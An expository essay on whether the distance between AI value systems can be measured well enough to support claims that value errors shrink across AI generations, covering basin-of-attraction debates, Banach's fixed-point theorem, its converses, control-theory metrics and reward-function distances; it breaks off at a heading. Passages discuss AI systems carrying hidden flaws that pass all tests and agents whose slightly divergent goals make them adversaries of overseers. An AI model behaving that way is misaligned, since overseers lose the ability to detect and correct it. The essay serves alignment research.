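# Can the distance between AI value systems be measured well enough for contraction arguments?

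## What a contraction argument about AI values says and requires

A contraction argument about AI values is a claim that small errors in an AI system's values will shrink from generation to generation, because AI systems help to make their successors. An AI whose values are nearly right will help to build a successor whose values are closer to right, and so on until the remaining error is too small to matter. If this is true, developers only need to get the first powerful system roughly right. Otherwise, early errors will persist or grow in later systems.

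The term "contraction" comes from mathematics, where it means a rule that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. A contraction argument therefore needs a way to measure distance, and it can be no better than the measure it uses. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between the values of two AI systems.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic estimated its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Here "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. Human researchers were still in control when METR, an independent evaluator, studied the company that autumn, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but AI systems already do a good deal of the work that produces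 their successors.

### The basin arguments

The informal version that later writers debate comes from *Corrigibility* (2017), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an agent that helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep control of their resources. Christiano argues that an ordinary agent will prefer to build agents that share its own preferences. If it starts with a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, it passes the distortion to its successors, and the distortion may get worse if they also copy badly. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the *overseer's* preferences. It may be mistaken about what those are, but it knows that the overseer would want the mistake reduced. A neighbourhood of starting preferences therefore leads to the same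 outcome, which Christiano calls a basin of attraction. He compares the AI systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than on a balance beam.

He calls the account "not at all formal", and two of his qualifications matter for any attempt to formalise it. He concedes that some "small" changes in the space of possible minds would still take an agent out of the basin, so developers must design agents whose likely errors avoid those directions. He also excludes agents that defer to the overseer only because they share the overseer's long-term goals and find deference useful. If such an agent's goals diverge even slightly from the overseer's, the two become adversaries. So two agents could have final goals equally close to the overseer's, with one inside the basin and the other outside it.

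In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai accepts the basin around corrigibility for the sake of argument, but points out that the overseer may be wrong about their own values. Dai lists ways this could happen: people overweight a contemporary religion or ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, reward moral certainty with status, and misjudge dangerous new situations. The overseer and the AI together would then act on distorted values, and even a perfectly corrigible AI would not correct them. To conclude that corrigible AI is safe, one needs another basin, around the values people would hold if they were not mistaken. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also start slightly wrong and recover, so corrigibility loses much of the advantage that Christiano claimed for it.

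Dai leaves open whether human values have such a basin. One commenter guessed that they do if people are careful enough, and that the basin is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. Another asked whether the process would settle in a single place, since a series of steps that each looked sensible at the time might lead to several different futures.

Roger Dearnaley argues in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* that a basin does exist. He starts from the premise that evolution gives an animal interests of its own, whereas a constructed agent has a maker and therefore a design specification, so any mismatch between its goals and its maker's is a fault. On his account, an AI is inside the basin if it has, or can work out, four propositions: fallible humans engineered its goals, so the goals may be wrong; humans would want those goals to match their own; that match is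 the correct specification; and where its wishes and theirs conflict, theirs take priority. All this fits in 231 words by his count, so he thinks a competent developer would have to blunder badly to miss the basin.

Dearnaley's supporting evidence is thin. He asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether humans would want a mistaken AI to correct its goals, took the sensible answer as a sign that the model was already in the basin, and reported similar answers to less leading questions. The answers show that GPT-4 could state the argument, but an agent can state an argument without acting on it. His follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, separates stating the argument from acting on it, and requires the AI to be roughly aligned already in that it cares about what humans want. It also sets out three core requirements. The AI must be willing to revise its goals,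 and the revisions must aim at what humans want. The third requirement, which covers most of what a sceptic would want proved, is that repeated revisions make net progress without leaving the basin on the way.

Jeremy Gillen disputes this point in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise a customer that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests expose leaks and drag, but predicting what the storm will do requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The storm stands for the situation of an AI that has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Gillen expects correction to remove the visible faults quickly and then stop making progress, partly because the easiest way to remove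 a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, which may leave its cause in place. He grants that every patch improves the odds a little, but he thinks the approach is almost certain to fail. He bases that estimate on rough, gut-level judgements about how many hidden flaws could pass all the tests.

### Banach's theorem

This disagreement is about where a process leads, and a mathematical theorem gives conditions under which a process must lead to one place. Applying it requires some definitions. A value system is whatever in an agent determines which outcomes or actions it favours. A single value, such as honesty, is one trait or principle, so a distance between two ideas of honesty is not a distance between two agents' value systems. A generation is one round in which existing AI systems help to train or correct a successor. The transmission map, T, is the rule that takes the value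 system of one generation to that of the next. It covers everything that shapes the successor, including the training data and the human overseers, so treating it as one unchanging rule is already an idealisation.

A metric d assigns a distance d(x, y) to every pair of value systems. The distance is never negative, is zero only when x and y are the same, and is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which means a detour through a third system is never shorter than the direct distance. A pseudometric meets the same conditions, except that two different value systems can be at distance zero. The share of questions on a fixed test that two systems answer differently is a pseudometric, because they may agree on the whole test and differ elsewhere.

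The map T is a contraction if there is a single number k below 1, the contraction factor, such that

d(T(x), T(y)) ≤ k · d(x, y)

for every x and y. A fixed point is a value system that T returns unchanged, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which repeated use of T leads to it. Christiano's ordinary agent, if it copies its own preferences perfectly, has T(v) = v. Every value system is then a fixed point and no error ever shrinks.

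Stefan Banach published his fixed-point theorem in 1922. A contraction that maps a complete metric space into itself has exactly one fixed point, and applying the contraction repeatedly from any starting point converges to it. A metric space is complete if every sequence whose members eventually all stay arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point in the space.

To prove this, suppose the move from the first value system to the second has length s. The next move has length at most ks, the one after that at most k²s, and the move after n generations at most kⁿs. The moves from generation n onward add up to at most kⁿs/(1 − k), which falls to zero as n grows, so later value systems get arbitrarily close to one another. Because the space is complete, the sequence converges to a limit, and T maps that limit to itself. T cannot have two fixed points, because it would have to both preserve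 and shrink the distance between them.

If the initial error is 1 and the factor is 0.8, the error is at most 0.8 after one generation, 0.64 after two, and 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, after ten. With a factor of 0.95, the error after ten generations could still be 0.60, and with 0.99 it could be 0.90, so knowing that errors shrink is of little use without knowing the factor. The factor depends on both the map and the metric, so the same process may have a different factor under another metric, or none below 1.

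### Agreement between lineages

Banach's theorem guarantees that a contraction has a fixed point, but not that this point is human values. Suppose one number describes a value system, with human values at 0. If each generation keeps 0.8 of its predecessor's error and training adds a constant bias of 0.06, then T(v) = 0.8v + 0.06. This map is a contraction with factor 0.8, and its fixed point is 0.3.

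If one lineage (a line of successive generations) starts at 1 and another at −1, after ten generations they stand at about 0.38 and 0.16. The gap between them has fallen from 2 to about 0.21, and an observer who compared only these two lineages would conclude that the process was working very well. But a third lineage that starts at exactly 0, with perfect values, stands at about 0.27 after ten generations, because the same contraction that drew the other two together has pulled it away from the target.

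So two lineages that approach each other will also approach human values only if T leaves human values unchanged, or nearly so. If one generation moves a system whose values match human values exactly by a distance e, the triangle inequality puts the fixed point within e/(1 − k) of human values. In the example, where e = 0.06 and k = 0.8, that bound is 0.3. The bound grows as the contraction slows, and at k = 0.99 the same e could put the fixed point as far as 6 units away.

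Put this way, Dai's and Gillen's objections could both hold even if the process contracts and the measured error between successive systems falls every time. Dai worries that the process settles on what overseers happen to endorse, and Gillen worries that it settles on whatever passes the available tests.

### Local and global contraction

The theorem in its basic form is global, since the inequality must hold for every pair of points in the space. If T were a global contraction with human values as its fixed point, even a system with reversed values, which most wants what humans least want, would help to build successors ever closer to human values. Dearnaley rejects this idea outright, arguing that an AI with a randomly chosen utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) would almost certainly start outside his basin of attraction. Christiano also writes of a neighbourhood and of getting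 "close enough".

The defensible claim is that the inequality holds locally, among value systems within some radius r of human values. Banach's theorem still applies there, provided that T maps every system in the region to a system in the region. With a bias of e per generation, a system at the edge could land up to kr + e from human values, so T keeps every system inside the region if e is at most (1 − k)r. If k = 0.8 and r = 1, the bias can be at most 0.2 per generation.

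A radius describes a basin only crudely when the basin is wider in some directions than in others. If the basin extends 10 units from the target in one direction and 0.1 in another, the largest distance that guarantees a system is inside, whatever its direction, is 0.1. A developer who knows only that a system is 0.5 from the target cannot tell whether it is inside.

### Why a basin claim is weaker

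A basin claim can hold without a contraction factor. It requires only a definition of when a sequence of value systems converges to a limit, and many metrics can give the same convergent sequences and limits.

If the target is again 0 and T(v) = v³, every system that starts strictly between −1 and 1 converges to 0, so that interval is the basin. Two systems that start at 0.9 and 0.8 move to about 0.73 and 0.51, and then to 0.39 and 0.13. The distance between them grows from 0.10 to 0.22 and then to 0.25 before it shrinks toward 0. A researcher who watched only the first two generations would see the systems move apart, even though they later converge. A system that starts at 1.1 is outside the basin and moves to 1.33, then 2.36, and keeps moving away from 0.

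Without a contraction factor, the argument also doesn't show how quickly errors shrink. Under the map T(v) = v/(1 + v), an error of 1 becomes 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. After ten generations it is about 0.09, slightly less than a factor of 0.8 would leave. After a hundred it is about 0.01, whereas a factor of 0.8 would leave less than a billionth. How long correction takes would matter to people living through the early generations. Dearnaley admits that his sense of "corrected" covers a future in which AI systems wipe out humanity, later recognise the mistake and recreate the species.

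In a follow-up, Dearnaley argues that even less is needed, because we don't have to know the end point as long as we can tell which of two nearby designs is "closer to the optimum". Such comparisons show which direction to move in, but they don't show that we will reach the optimum. For example, errors of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 shrink at every step, but if the pattern continues they approach 0.5 rather than 0.

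### What the distance must do

A full contraction argument, the kind that yields a number like 0.11 after ten generations, asks five things of its distance.

- It must be defined for every system in the sequence. Successive generations may differ in size and architecture, and one may act in situations that an earlier one never met. If the sequence begins with human overseers, or has their values as its target, the distance must cover people as well.
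- The transmission map must stay inside the space. A successor may draw distinctions that its predecessor lacked, so that its values concern outcomes the old description left out. The map then leads out of the space on which anyone defined the distance, and the inequality has nothing to say about the result.
- The space must be complete. On the numbers above 0, with 0 itself left out, halving is a contraction with no fixed point, because the only candidate is missing. In the same way, a sequence of value systems that real agents could have might close in on one that no agent could have. With a pseudometric there is a further snag, since the limit is at best unique up to distance zero and may stand for many different value systems.
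- Small distances must mean small harm. This is a substantive claim about the world, and it can fail even where the mathematics is in order, as with Christiano's agents whose slight divergence from the overseer makes them adversaries.
- Someone must be able to estimate it, and fairly precisely. Suppose an error really falls from 0.10 to 0.08 in one generation, a factor of 0.8, and each measurement may be off by 0.02. The observed ratio could then be anything from 0.5 to 1.25, and the upper end of that range describes a process in which errors grow.

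## How the choice of distance decides whether a process contracts

The examples below show how choosing a different distance can move a contraction factor from one side of 1 to the other. They are invented and far simpler than any AI system, but readers can check every number.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose two numbers describe how far a system's values are from the target. The first, a, is how much too keen the system is to please its users. The second, b, is a bias in how it grades the training examples for its successor. Each generation halves both errors, but the grading bias also adds twice its own size to the successor's keenness to please:

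a′ = 0.5a + 2b
b′ = 0.5b

In matrix form, each generation multiplies the error vector (a, b) by [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]. The difference between two systems follows the same rule, so whatever happens to the length of an error vector also happens to the distance between two lineages. A system that starts with no excess keenness and a grading bias of 1 develops like this:

| Generation | a | b | Ordinary length | Length with b counted eight times |
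|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.02 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.51 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.063 | 1.002 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The ordinary length, √(a² + b²), doubles in the first generation and doesn't fall below its starting value until the fifth. The process is not a contraction under this measure, because one generation can multiply the length by as much as 2.12. The weighted length, √(a² + (8b)²), shrinks in every generation, to at most about 0.64 of its previous value, whatever the starting point. It starts at 8 because it gives a grading bias a large weight from the beginning, before the bias has affected a.

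Any weight above about 2.67, not just 8, makes the process a contraction. A weight of 3 gives a factor of 0.93, and a weight of 100 gives 0.51. An analyst who can choose the weight can therefore also choose the factor, within limits.

The limits come from the eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching, so that Av = λv. A norm is a rule for the length of a vector under which doubling the vector doubles its length, and both lengths in the table are norms. In any norm whatever, the length of Av is |λ| times the length of v. If |λ| is 1 or more, the matrix fails to shrink v, and no norm can make it a contraction. (Complex eigenvalues, which combine turning with stretching, lead to the same result by a slightly longer argument.)

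Changing the units doesn't change the eigenvalues. If D is the matrix that rescales the errors, the process in the new units is DAD⁻¹, which multiplies the rescaled vector Dv by the same λ. In the example both eigenvalues are 0.5, so no norm gives a contraction factor below 0.5. If each generation instead multiplied the grading bias by 1.1, a system at (1, 0.3) would move to (1.1, 0.33), and its error would grow by 10% per generation in every norm. Conversely, if all the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, the matrix is a contraction in some norm. For linear processes like this one, the eigenvalues therefore determine whether errors eventually shrink, and the choice of norm affects only how the measured error changes along the way.

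A temporary increase in distance can still decide the outcome. A real process would follow a linear rule only near the target, if anywhere. Suppose that correction works as described within 1.5 of the target in ordinary length, and that systems further out resist it. The system in the table starts inside this region, at 1.00, but its successor is at 2.06, where the halving rule no longer applies. A system that could err in any direction is sure to stay inside only if it starts within 1.5/2.12, or about 0.71, of the target. Dearnaley's third requirement for a basin concerns this kind of overshoot, and the eigenvalues alone don't show whether a process meets it.

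### Failure rates and their logarithms

Now suppose one number p describes a system, where p is the share of its decisions that go against the values it should have. Each generation halves p. One lineage starts at 8% and another at 2%, so they move to 4% and 1%, then to 2% and 0.5%. The difference between them falls from 6 percentage points to 3 and then 1.5. If distance is the absolute difference in p, the process is a contraction with factor 0.5, and its fixed point is p = 0.

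People often compare small rates by their ratio, which amounts to measuring distance by the difference of their logarithms. The first lineage fails four times as often as the second in every generation, so the distance |log p − log q| never changes and the contraction factor is exactly 1. The fixed point at zero also disappears, because zero has no logarithm and would be infinitely far from every other rate. On this scale, each lineage moves the same distance, log 2, in every generation and never converges.

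Which description is better depends on how people use the systems. If each generation makes a million decisions, the two lineages cause 80,000 and 20,000 failures at the start and about 78 and 20 after ten generations, so the gap hardly matters by then. If the number of decisions instead doubles each generation, they cause 80,000 and 20,000 failures in every generation.

A process can also contract under the logarithmic distance but not under the absolute difference, so the logarithmic scale isn't simply the stricter of the two. One such process replaces the failure rate p by √(0.01p), which moves it halfway to 1% on a logarithmic scale. Lineages at 0.01% and 0.04% move to 0.1% and 0.2%. Their ratio falls from 4 to 2, so the logarithmic distance halves, while the absolute difference more than triples, from 0.03 to 0.1 percentage points.

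### Errors that the distance leaves out

In another version of the example with two kinds of error, a halves and b grows by half in each generation, and neither affects the other. An evaluator has a good test for a and none for b, so the evaluator measures the distance between two systems as the difference between their values of a. This distance is a pseudometric, and under it the process is a contraction with factor 0.5.

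After ten generations, a system that starts at (1, 0.01) has an a of about 0.001 and a b of 0.58. Two generations later its b is 1.30, which is more than the total initial error. The limit the lineages converge to includes every system with a = 0, however large its b.

Including b in the distance would solve the problem in principle, but an evaluator might not notice the problem for some time. Measured by ordinary length, the system's error falls from 1.00 to 0.08 over four generations before it starts to rise. A researcher who stopped after the fourth generation would have five falling measurements from a genuine metric and would wrongly conclude that the process contracts.

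An error that the distance omits can later affect what the distance measures. In the first example, the grading bias b feeds into a. If the evaluator compares only a, the systems (0, 0) and (0, 1) are at distance zero, but their successors are 2 apart, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. So a process can contract under a pseudometric only if systems at distance zero always have successors at distance zero. Evaluators could test this by taking two systems with the same scores, letting each help to train a successor in the same way, and checking whether the successors' scores also match. A mismatch would refute the contraction claim, but a match would be weaker evidence for it, because the scores would also match if a hidden difference were growing without affecting them.

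### What related distances agree on

Two distances d and ρ are bilipschitz equivalent if there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that

c₁ · d(x, y) ≤ ρ(x, y) ≤ c₂ · d(x, y)

for every x and y. The ordinary and weighted lengths in the table are related in this way, with constants 1 and 8. Distances related like this agree on which sequences converge, on their limits and on whether the space is complete. They can disagree about whether a single generation brings two systems closer. If T shrinks ρ by a factor k, then after n generations

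d(Tⁿ(x), Tⁿ(y)) ≤ (c₂/c₁) · kⁿ · d(x, y).

In the example, the right-hand side is 8 × 0.64ⁿ times the initial distance. After one generation, this allows the ordinary distance to grow to about five times its starting value, which is more than the process can produce. From the fifth generation on, it keeps the distance below its starting value, so five generations together contract the ordinary distance even though one generation does not. Mathematicians call such a repetition a contractive iterate, and *On Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Fixed Point Convergence* (2026) uses contractive iterates to characterise when a process converges.

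A smaller factor isn't necessarily better. The weight of 100 lowers the factor to 0.51 but raises the multiplier from 8 to 100, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the ordinary distance will be below its starting value until the seventh generation.

The mathematician Ioan Rus states the general result and adds an estimate of the remaining error. The distance d from a system to the fixed point is at most c₂/(c₁(1 − k)) times the distance the next generation moves. With the weight of 8, this multiplier is about 22, so the bound allows a lineage that moves only 0.01 in a generation to be 0.22 from the fixed point. The true worst case in the example is about 0.085, which is still more than eight times the movement, so a lineage that has nearly stopped changing may have a good deal of error left.

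Differences in failure rates and differences in their logarithms are not bilipschitz equivalent distances, because two rates near zero can differ by a tiny amount but a very large ratio. Between 1% and 100% the distances are equivalent, since the difference in natural logarithms is always between 1 and 100 times the difference in rates. But a rate that halves every generation falls below 1% within seven generations, and its fixed point, zero, is also outside that range.

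Topological equivalence is a looser relation between distances, which requires only that the two agree on which sequences converge and to what limits. The constants c₁ and c₂ need not exist, so we may be able to infer almost nothing about the size of one distance from how small the other is.

### The converse theorems

A defender of a contraction argument might look for a distance under which the process contracts. Mathematicians have shown that such a distance nearly always exists.

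Bessaga (1959), in *On the converse of Banach "fixed-point principle"*, proved the first result of this kind. If a map T and all its repetitions (T applied twice, three times and so on) each have exactly one fixed point, then for any factor k between 0 and 1 there is a complete metric under which T is a contraction with factor k. The condition on repetitions excludes cycles. For example, the map T(v) = −v has only 0 as a fixed point, but it swaps 1 and −1, so the distance between them stays the same under every metric and T can't be a contraction. The survey *Fixed points and completeness in metric and in generalized metric spaces* (2015) states the theorem in two parts. If no repetition has more than one fixed point, a suitable metric exists, and if some repetition also has a fixed point, a suitable complete metric exists.

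Bessaga's theorem can apply even when errors grow in the ordinary sense. The map T(v) = 2v doubles every error, but it meets the theorem's condition because 0 is the only fixed point of the map and of all its repetitions. Define the distance between two non-zero numbers x and y as |1/x − 1/y|, and the distance between x and 0 as |1/x|. This is a complete metric, and T halves every distance in it. Errors of 1, 2, 4 and 8 are at distances 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 from the target, so a system whose errors doubled at each step would count as converging to the target. *A short proof of the converse to the contraction principle* (2000) shows that if a map meets Bessaga's condition and never sends two different points to the same place, the metric can always be chosen so that every distance shrinks by exactly the same factor.

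We can exclude metrics like this one by requiring topological equivalence with the original distance. Philip Meyers proved a converse to Banach's theorem with this requirement in 1967. *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017) states it for compact spaces, such as an interval that includes its end points. If T is continuous, every starting point leads to the same fixed point, and some whole neighbourhood of that point shrinks onto it, then for any k there is a topologically equivalent complete metric under which T contracts with factor k.

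Requiring topological equivalence excludes the worst cases, but we still cannot infer speed from the contraction factor. The slow process T(v) = v/(1 + v) has no contraction factor in ordinary distance, but each generation raises 1/v by exactly 1. We can therefore define the distance between x and y as |2^(−1/x) − 2^(−1/y)|, with 2^(−1/0) taken as 0. On the interval from 0 to 1, this metric is complete and topologically equivalent to the ordinary distance, and T halves every distance in it. Replacing 2 with 1000 changes the factor to 0.001. After 99 generations, an initial error of 1 has fallen only to 0.01, but the base-2 distance to the target is about 10⁻³⁰, which on its own would wrongly suggest that the error had vanished long before.

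Leader (1977), in *A Topological Characterization of Banach Contractions*, showed that a continuous map contracts under some topologically equivalent metric if and only if every starting point leads to the same fixed point and the starting points within some neighbourhood of it converge uniformly. Uniformly means that, for any given distance, there is a number of steps after which all of them stay within that distance of the fixed point. This second condition can fail even when every lineage converges. Suppose value systems lie on a circle, with positions running from 0 to 1 and the target where 0 and 1 meet, and let T take the square root of the position. A system at 0.0001 is almost at the target, but its successors are at 0.01, 0.1, 0.32 and 0.56 before they approach the target from the other side. Every lineage converges to the target, but some systems arbitrarily close to it first move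 almost as far away as the circle allows, so no topologically equivalent metric makes this process a contraction.

The condition is easy to overlook. *Even continuity and the Banach contraction principle* (1978) gives a counterexample to one of Meyers's corollaries and adds a further condition on repeated applications of the map. *On the Edelstein Contractive Mapping Theorem* describes a map that integrates continuous functions on the whole real line. This map brings any two functions closer in a suitable metric, but it is not a Banach contraction in any equivalent metric.

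Daskalakis and his co-authors wanted a converse that would also bound the number of steps. They object that Bessaga's metric "might not have any relation to d", the distance in which people want to know the error, and that topological equivalence is too weak to fix this. Their own theorem shows that, for any contraction factor and any tolerance, there is a tailored metric in which being close enough to the fixed point guarantees that the error under d is within the tolerance. The number of generations this takes then follows from the tailored metric.

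Their construction of such a metric first replaces the distance between two points with the largest distance that their lineages ever reach, which removes any early growth. For the systems (0, 0) and (0, 1) in the table, that is 2.06 instead of 1. It then counts how many more steps a point needs to come close to the fixed point, and multiplies the distance by 1/k for each extra step. Finally, it takes shortest paths to restore the triangle inequality. Each application of T reduces the count by one, which multiplies the distance by k. Because the metric is built to make T contract, writing it down requires already knowing where each lineage goes and how long it takes to get there.

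The same paper gives an example from power iteration, a widely used algorithm that finds the direction a matrix stretches most. The algorithm repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, resetting its length to 1 each time. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, Daskalakis and colleagues give two vectors whose ordinary distance rises from about 0.14 to more than 0.19 in one step. They then measure distance as the difference between the vectors' ratios of second coordinate to first. The ratios are 2 and 3 before the step and 1 and 1.5 after it, so this distance halves, as it does for every pair. The metric is meaningful because they also prove that a small value of it implies a small ordinary error. But its definition uses the direction that the algorithm is meant to find.

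Saying that AI values contract in some distance therefore adds little to saying that they converge. If any distance is allowed, the first claim doesn't even imply the second, as the map that doubles every error shows. To make a stronger claim, the defender has to justify the distance before examining the process, and for a reason other than that the process shrinks it, such as a connection between the distance and harm.

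A researcher might fit a weight to the first few generations and then predict that the distance with that same weight will shrink by at least a third in each of the next few. That prediction could fail, so its success would be evidence about the process. It would not show whether the distance measured anything that people should care about.

The converse theorems also assume that T stays the same. *Weakly contractive iterated function systems and beyond* (2020) notes that Meyers's theorem covers a single map, and that in general no single metric makes several maps all contractions. Suppose developers alternate between two training recipes. Under the first, the grading bias b feeds into a, as in the table, and under the second, a feeds into b in the same way. Each recipe alone is a contraction if we count one error eight times, b for the first recipe and a for the second. But when the recipes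 alternate, a system at (0, 1) moves to (2, 0.5) under the first and then to (1, 4.25) under the second, and another round takes it to about (4.5, 19.1). Errors grow roughly 4.5-fold every two generations, although using either recipe throughout would have shrunk them toward zero.

### Tailored metrics in control theory

A defender can correctly reply that engineers routinely look for a convenient metric, and that this is considered legitimate. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine set out contraction analysis for control systems in 1998, and control engineers use it to prove that vehicles, robots and estimation algorithms return to their intended course after a disturbance. In a later paper, *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis*, they write that the method "relies on finding a suitable metric".

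The method starts from equations for how the state x of a system changes. It considers two trajectories an infinitesimal displacement δx apart and measures the squared length of the displacement as δxᵀMδx, where M is a matrix of weights that may vary with the state and with time. Counting the second error eight times corresponds to an M with 1 and 64 on its diagonal. If the length of the displacement shrinks at some minimum rate everywhere, so does the length of any path between two trajectories, and all trajectories converge on one another exponentially. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021) show in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* that, conversely, a suitable M exists if trajectories converge exponentially.

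Engineers find M in several ways. Sometimes rescaling the variables is enough, and sometimes the weights come from physics, as *Analytical SLAM Without Linearization* (2015) notes of the inertia of a mechanical system. *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics* describes how to search for M by computer when the equations are known, and Tsukamoto and his co-authors review methods that train neural networks to approximate it.

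Searching for M is legitimate because engineers translate the result back into ordinary distance. They can do this because they require M's weights to stay between two positive bounds, which makes the tailored length bilipschitz equivalent to the ordinary one. In the version for step-by-step processes that Tsukamoto and colleagues give, the ordinary distance between an undisturbed and a disturbed trajectory shrinks geometrically, up to a fixed multiplier, towards a limit set by the size of the disturbance. In the two-error example with weight 8, a nudge of at most e per generation leaves a lasting error of at most 8e/(1 − 0.64), or about 22e. The corresponding bound without the change of metric was e/(1 − k), so the tailored metric introduces the factor of 8. The final bound is in the engineer's original units, such as metres or degrees. Another engineer using a different M might get a looser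 or tighter bound, but the two could not reach contradictory conclusions about where the vehicle ends up.

A tailored metric can also show that a region is safe. In the example, every system for which √(a² + (8b)²) is at most 1.5 lies within 1.5 of the target in ordinary length. Since the weighted length never grows, no lineage that starts in this region can leave it. The region allows a keenness to please of up to 1.5 but a grading bias of less than 0.19. It is smaller than necessary, since a system with a grading bias of 0.7 and no other error would also stay within 1.5. But it limits early growth, which the eigenvalues could not do.

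Control theorists are equally explicit that a contracting process need not reach a fixed point if the process changes over time. Tsukamoto and his co-authors give the example ẋ = −x + eᵗ, where ẋ is the rate of change of x. Trajectories that start at 0 and 1 are less than 0.01 apart at time 5, but both are above 74 and rising ever faster.

An AI developer who wanted to borrow the method would lack two things that the control engineer has. First, no one can write down the equations of the transmission map for a real generation of AI systems, so the developer cannot search for a contraction metric in the usual way. Learning a metric from recorded trajectories may be an alternative, and Tsukamoto and his co-authors describe proposals for doing so when the equations are unknown. But this needs many trajectories that cover the region of interest, and a developer has a handful of generations from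 one or two lineages. Second, the developer has no ordinary distance to translate the result back into. The engineer can state an error in metres, which people already understand, but a distance of 2 between value systems has no meaning until someone says what the distance measures and why it matters.

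## Distances between goals written as reward functions

Researchers have come closest to saying what a distance between value systems means when those systems are reward functions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by rewarding them, developers often learn a reward function from human data and need to know how far it is from the one they intended. The distances developed for this purpose are related to regret, which is how much an agent loses under one reward function when it acts on another.

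A reward function R gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each step in which an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps later multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1. J(π) is the average return of a policy π, and policies with a higher J rank higher under R. When there are finitely many states and actions, R is a finite list of numbers, and the obvious distance between two such lists is the L2 distance, the ordinary length of their difference.

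### Why raw numerical difference fails

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples in which the L2 distance between reward functions misrepresents how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward function R by a positive constant leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, but a large enough constant can move it as far from R as we like. Multiplying R by a tiny positive number ε and by −ε gives two reward functions that are very close in L2 distance but rank policies in opposite orders.

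Utility functions, which score outcomes rather than steps, are likewise fixed only up to a positive scale and a constant. Suppose an agent gives three outcomes the scores 3, 1 and 0. It is indifferent between the second outcome for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the third. Doubling the scores and adding 1 gives 7, 3 and 1, and the agent is still indifferent between the same two options. Nobody could tell from the agent's choices which set of scores it has.

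Reward functions can also differ by potential shaping. To shape a reward function, choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. For example, a robot starts at a door and can walk into a hall. From the hall it can go to a desk, which ends the task and earns 10, or back to the door. If γ is 0.9, the hall has potential 5 and the other places have potential 0, the rewards change like this:

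| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Door to hall | 0 | 4.5 |
| Hall to desk | 10 | 5 |
| Hall to door | 0 | −5 |

Walking straight to the desk returns 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original rewards and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the shaped ones. Walking into the hall and back out returns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by collecting the 4.5 repeatedly. The two lists of rewards are about 8.4 apart in L2 distance but rank all policies identically. In general, shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts. Andrew Ng and two co-authors proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are best, in any environment.

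When an action's outcome is random, reward can also be moved between the possible next states without changing the average. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 for reaching them have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5. Skalse and his co-authors call this change S′-redistribution. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. A distance between preferences must therefore be zero for all such pairs, which makes it a pseudometric on reward functions.

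### A process that halves every reward

Suppose each generation halves every number in its reward function before passing it on, so that T(R) = R/2. The L2 distance between any two lineages also halves each generation, so the process is a contraction with factor 0.5. Its fixed point is the reward function that is zero everywhere. After ten generations, a distance of 1 falls to about 0.001, and a plot of the distance would show an exact exponential decline.

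But every successor still ranks policies exactly as its first ancestor did, so a lineage that started with reversed values still has them. Under a distance that ignores scale, T leaves every distance unchanged, so the contraction factor is exactly 1. This is the same as Christiano's agent that copies its own preferences perfectly, except that the rewards get smaller.

The L2 distance can also grow while preferences converge. Suppose each generation multiplies the utility of the first outcome by 4 and that of the second by 2, and leaves the utility of a third at 0. Two agents with utilities (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) then have successors with (4, 2, 0) and (4, 4, 0), so the L2 distance doubles from 1 to 2. Yet the ratio of the second outcome's utility to the first's falls from 1 to 0.5 in one lineage and from 2 to 1 in the other. The gap between these ratios halves in every generation, as in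 the power iteration example, and both lineages come to care about little except the first outcome.

The ratio is the same for an agent with utilities (1, 1, 0) and one with utilities (−1, −1, 0), although they want opposite things. Their descendants also want opposite things in every generation. More generally, any linear rule T satisfies T(−R) = −T(R), so some reward function and its negative stay opposed in every generation unless the rule wipes out every preference. Under a distance that always puts opposites at its maximum, such a rule therefore can't be a global contraction. At most, it can be a contraction within a region around the target.

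### EPIC and the choice of sample

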